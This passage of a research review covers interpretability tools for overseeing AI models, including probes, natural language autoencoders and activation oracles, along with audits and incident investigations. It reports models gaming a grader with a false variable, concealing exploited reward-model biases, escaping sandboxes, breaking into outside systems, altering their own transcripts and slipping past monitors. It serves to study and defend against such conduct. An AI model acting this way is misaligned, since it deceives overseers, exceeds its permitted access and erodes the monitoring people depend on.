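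The probe was trained on a broad collection of falsehoods, most of which contradicted something earlier in the conversation. A difference between the two models that was unrelated to lying could still have shifted its scores. But in another test, probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that earlier probes had been ineffective in this setting, and that results comparing probes with text monitors have generally been mixed.

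Comparisons between probes and text monitors are often unfair because the probe has been trained on labelled examples of the task and the monitor has not. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which uses probes to predict when a recruited AI agent gives in, also trains a word-based classifier on the same labelled cases, which helps separate the benefit of training from the benefit of reading activations. Untrained monitors that read the agent's reasoning did far worse than the probe.

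Even if a detector beats a text classifier in a fair comparison, that doesn't prove the text lacked the information, since a better classifier might have found it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about its own comparison. The identical denials are stronger evidence because no text classifier could have told them apart.

### Is a detector useful if nobody knows how it works?

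An operator needs a detector that works on the service's own traffic, whether or not the model uses the information the detector picks up. Relying on a surface feature does no harm as long as that feature keeps occurring with the behaviour the operator wants to catch. For example, if most spam is written in a particular style, a spam filter can work well by detecting that style.

On one view, probes should not be judged by whether they explain the model. Marks considers a probe used only as a classifier to be ordinary machine learning, not interpretability. The Google DeepMind team expected linear probes to have many practical uses as monitors that need little compute. Kramár and colleagues cite earlier research where probes often detected dangerous conversations and deception sooner and more efficiently than text classifiers.

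The operator needs to know when the detector will stop working, and good results on familiar data don't show this. Google's averaging probes worked on short prompts but missed nearly all the attacks in long ones. An operator who knows that a probe relies on question format can test it on other formats. Otherwise, the operator has to try many kinds of input and may miss the kind that makes the probe fail.

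A probe's alarm also gives a reviewer little information. *PRISM* (2026) points out that a classifier can indicate that something relevant to safety may be present, but not which instruction caused the alarm or whether that instruction is new. Models or users that adapt to a detector can also defeat it, even if it passes every test described here.

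## What has inspection achieved on the largest models?

Researchers have tested most detectors on open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The main exceptions are the misuse probes in Claude and Gemini. Anyone who wants to inspect a leading model needs to know whether a method gets better or worse as models grow, and whether it has ever found anything in a leading commercial model. These questions need separate evidence, because a probe might work equally well at 4 and 8 billion parameters but never have been tried on Claude, and a tool might find a fault in one version of Claude but miss a similar fault in the next.

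### Does the same detector work better on a larger model?

To test this fairly, researchers would have to build the same detector for several sizes of one model family, with the same training data and test questions. Two studies from earlier sections come close, though with only two sizes per family. Subhnil and colleagues predicted which attempts at maths problems would fail, and Oldfield and colleagues detected answers that a hint had changed. These are their AUROCs:

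| What the detector looks for | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Failing attempts at maths problems | Qwen3 4B: 0.81 | Qwen3 8B: 0.81 |
| Answers changed by a hint | Qwen3 14B: 0.96 | Qwen3 32B: 0.97 |
| Answers changed by a hint | Gemma 4 12B: 0.98 | Gemma 4 31B: 0.97 |

The scores hardly change with size, but the larger model in each pair is only two to three times as big as the smaller one. Mallen and colleagues covered a wider range in their experiments with Alice and Bob, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and found no significant variation between models. However, their eight models came from more than one family.

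The performance of other methods did change with model size. Min and colleagues' anomaly detector flagged more of the plainly worded harmful requests on the larger of two Qwen2.5 models, but it also flagged more of the harmless prompts. TrojAI's weight-statistics detectors got worse as models grew.

Even a careful comparison of smaller and larger models can mislead, because they fail on different questions. The larger model's remaining failures may be harder to predict by any method, as with longer reasoning, so a lower prediction score wouldn't necessarily mean that its activations are less informative.

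There is no clear trend in these results, and it would be a long extrapolation from 32 billion parameters to the leading commercial models.

### Translating an activation into words

The most detailed public evidence about a leading model comes from Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand what to look for.

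A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation and describes it in words. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation should be further from the original. The training works as follows:

1. Make both models from copies of the model under study. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one whose activations it has to rebuild.
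2. Have Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and list what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. Train the verbaliser to write these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to turn the lists back into activations.
3. Take a new activation h, have the verbaliser describe it, and have the reconstructor turn the description into a rebuilt activation ĥ.
4. Compute the error, ‖h − ĥ‖². Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors.
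5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for many activations.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Suppose the only activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor turns the description of (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.2), the error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the error for (0, 1) is the same, the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. A reconstructor that always gave the mean would score 0. Anthropic's NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after step 2 and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end, so the finished descriptions still left out 20% to 40% of the variation.

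Nothing in steps 3 to 5 rewards the verbaliser for writing true or readable text, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code. In some early runs without step 2, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To test for a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

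The researchers trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and the much more capable Opus 4.6. The Opus version had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information the researchers knew should be there. Each NLA had its own training settings and budget, and the researchers caution against treating the three as a controlled comparison, so these results don't establish that the method improves with scale.

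### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and in one case replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" probably didn't trigger the Russian, because the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

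They then examined five such conversations, each of which switched to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to well before it did so, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. This is the most convincing result from the audit, because anyone with access to the data can confirm the fault without trusting the NLA.

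In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

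They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly individual sparse-autoencoder features influence an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active from the original problem onwards and outweighed a feature for 92 that came from the tool. The graph supports the claim that the model relied on its own earlier answer, but gives less support to the claim about deception, which concerns how the model represented what it was doing.

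Anthropic also used an NLA in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the model was instructed not to use macros, but it used one and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, though nothing in the model's written output did. A reviewer could have spotted the false variable by reading the code, but the descriptions also suggested a reason for it.

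### Editing a description to test it

Researchers can also use an NLA to test whether a description is related to the model's behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit", which suggested that the model had already chosen its next rhyme. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at that point. When the change to the activation was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

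This experiment has a weakness, because an activation built from a text that repeatedly mentions mice might make the word "mouse" more likely in any context. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it in the system prompt that it would be rewarded for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description of one token in the system prompt and adjusted the activation as before. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit contained no number, so the description had captured something about the reward that influenced the model's choice.

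### Unspoken signs that the model recognised a test

Developers mostly look for evaluation awareness in what a model writes. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

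Nobody can directly check whether the model treated the scenario as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA's readings rose and fell when they should. They took 50 random tokens from each reply and had another model judge whether any of the NLA's 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two researchers compared 186 of these judgements with their own and agreed with 97%.

| Comparison | Expected result | What happened |
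|---|---|---|
| Tests and ordinary coding sessions | More signs of recognition in tests | Above 5% in 10 of 16 tests; 2 of 50 coding sessions |
| Activations shifted towards or away from "this is a test" | More or fewer signs | As expected in all six tests |
| Test prompts rewritten to look realistic | Fewer signs | Equal or lower in all eleven tests, some differences within noise |

In seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The two coding sessions were conversations about designing tests, so they weren't random errors.

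The second comparison shows only that the NLA can describe a signal that researchers have added to the activations. Subtracting the signal is more informative. In three safety tests, this reduced both the NLA's readings and the model's own written remarks about being tested, so both seem to depend on that signal.

The third comparison can't fully separate recognising a test from noticing its format. In one example, a chemistry question with four lettered options was rewritten as a chatty message from someone who had just run an experiment. Devbunova found that a probe for evaluation awareness in a smaller model had mostly learned to recognise exam format, and an NLA could also be describing format. However, the researchers told the judging model to ignore descriptions of format alone, and for some programming tests the NLA named the benchmark. Even so, a model can recognise a well-known set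 of problems without behaving differently.

The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, 50 descriptions would produce a false sign in about 5% of conversations, and 500 would produce one in about 39%. Sampling can also miss real signs. On the blackmail test, the NLA descriptions indicated a test less often than the model's own writing did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens seldom came from the relevant passage. The paper recommends using the readings only to compare tests or conditions. These comparisons can help a developer identify which good results deserve less trust.

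### Searching for a hidden goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known, planted motive. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it did so.

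An AI agent then investigated the model with various tools. It succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them. Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's output linked this to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but did not reliably help agents find out why the model added it.

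The NLA didn't help when agents could search only the early training data, which contained the fictional study, because the agents found the study almost immediately anyway. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

The result depended on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at two-thirds of the network's depth mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Anthropic used that depth when it compared NLAs for its three Claude models. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding can't know which layer to read, and reading several layers multiplies the work.

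### Plausible descriptions can be wrong

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions against the original texts. Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about names or quotations, and most of the false ones were still related to the subject. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

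True statements were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so Anthropic's researchers give more weight to claims that appear repeatedly. This helps against random errors, but the verbaliser's systematic mistakes would recur too. The researchers also deleted statements one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. It rose more on average when the deleted statement was true than when it was false, but the differences were too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

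All of these checks concern statements about the text, which people can look up, but a claim that the model was trying to mislead a grader can't be checked that way. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may add a plausible inference that the activation doesn't contain. Step 2 could encourage this, because the instructions told Claude Opus 4.5 to focus on what a model must be "thinking about". The paper acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases.

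Errors of omission are even harder to notice. A model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, even if other methods can find it in the model's activations. An NLA built from the same model might have the same limitation.

### How an activation oracle can learn to ignore a secret

An activation oracle is a related tool that answers questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" It learns from activations paired with questions and known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores of their own oracles by about ten percentage points in either direction. The oracles also gave confident but fabricated answers, and the question itself hints at a plausible answer.

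*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, July 2026) describes a more specific problem. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game. Each copy had one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and could give clues but was not supposed to say the word. They then trained oracles on activations from different copies and asked each oracle for the secret word. The table shows the results for copies trained only on the game.

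| Source of the oracle's training activations | Gave the exact word | Gave the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the same model it would inspect did worst. A probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the secret word, so the oracle had the information but had learned not to report it. This is probably because the word was present in all of its training activations but was never needed to answer a training question, so training did not penalize the oracle for ignoring it.

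Every oracle did worse on copies that refused to discuss the word at all, and the gaps between the oracles were smaller. These results come from one fairly small model with planted secrets, but they give auditors a reason to also try an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model.

NLAs could in principle develop the same kind of blind spot. The reconstructor's last step applies learned weights and adds a set of biases. If a hidden goal adds the same amount to every activation, the biases can supply that amount, so mentioning the goal in the verbaliser's text wouldn't improve the reconstruction. The FVE wouldn't reveal the omission, because it counts only differences from the mean activation. Still, the experiment with Haiku 3.5 shows that an NLA can expose a persistent motive, at least in the right layer.

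### Activations in incident investigations

Anthropic now also uses activations to investigate real failures. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the company's interpretability team had shifted from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research into how models think and generalise.

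One reason for the change is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey argues that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which its written reasoning may not show. The team has contributed to Anthropic's investigations of several cybersecurity incidents, including one during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

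Investigators of another incident apparently did not use activations. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. According to the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report mentions activations or interpretability. METR also reported that it could not run the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

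The transcripts were not fully reliable evidence, because the agents had looked for ways to edit them and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. Henry argues that this is a reason to examine what a model computes as well as what it writes. But investigators normally recover activations after an incident by running the same model on the same text, and an altered transcript would produce different activations from those in the original run.

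They could avoid this only if the operator had saved the activations at the time. For the 32-layer example in the first section, with two bytes per number, saving the whole residual stream takes about 260 megabytes per 1,000 tokens. Saving one layer takes about 8 megabytes, which is more practical but would limit what investigators could later look for.

A text monitor might have been enough in this case. OpenAI reports that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, had it been running. The incident shows that investigators may lack access to a model's internals when they need it, but it doesn't show that activations were necessary for a warning.

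### Can activations replace visible reasoning?

Reading a model's written reasoning works only while the model writes down what matters. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

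The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports a test of how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

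In another test, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

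Developers have reported similar trends. Lindsey writes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined possible causes and found that models that predicted text better after their initial training could also do more without writing out their reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning could make models better at controlling what their reasoning reveals. The researchers treat both abilities as imperfect signs of how hard a model is to monitor, but expect written reasoning to become less useful as models grow.

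Methods that read activations could help when a model doesn't write its reasoning down, but AISI concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Probes take almost no extra compute, but each one detects only what its builders trained it to find. An NLA can reveal something nobody thought to look for, but it generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens, and agents often produce much longer transcripts. NLAs are therefore suited to investigating selected passages, and an investigator first needs some other reason to suspect a passage.

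The loss of visible reasoning also makes activation methods harder to validate. Researchers often check what they infer from activations against what the model writes, as Anthropic did when it subtracted the test signal. If models write less about what they are doing, researchers will have to rely more on planted behaviours and other indirect evidence.

### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers can't repeat Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6, because they have neither its activations nor the training data that confirmed the language fault. They can still test the method, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code along with trained NLAs for several open models. Neuronpedia also hosts a public demonstration. The main stage of training the NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, which a well-funded university group could afford.

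The original Jacobian lens averages its measurements over many tokens with equal weight, so a few very noisy ones can distort the result. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer version that groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and learns how much weight to give it. In practice, this mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, the new lens more reliably revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present this as an early result. Anyone can try the lens on Qwen3.6-27B using the published code.

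Outsiders can check some claims about commercial models from behaviour alone. Anyone can send Opus 4.6 the system prompt that rewards even numbers and the request for an odd one. When Anthropic's researchers tried this through the public service, they could not reproduce the behaviour they saw internally. They attribute the difference to the exact sampling settings, and note that small changes to the prompt also affect whether the model gives an odd or an even number.
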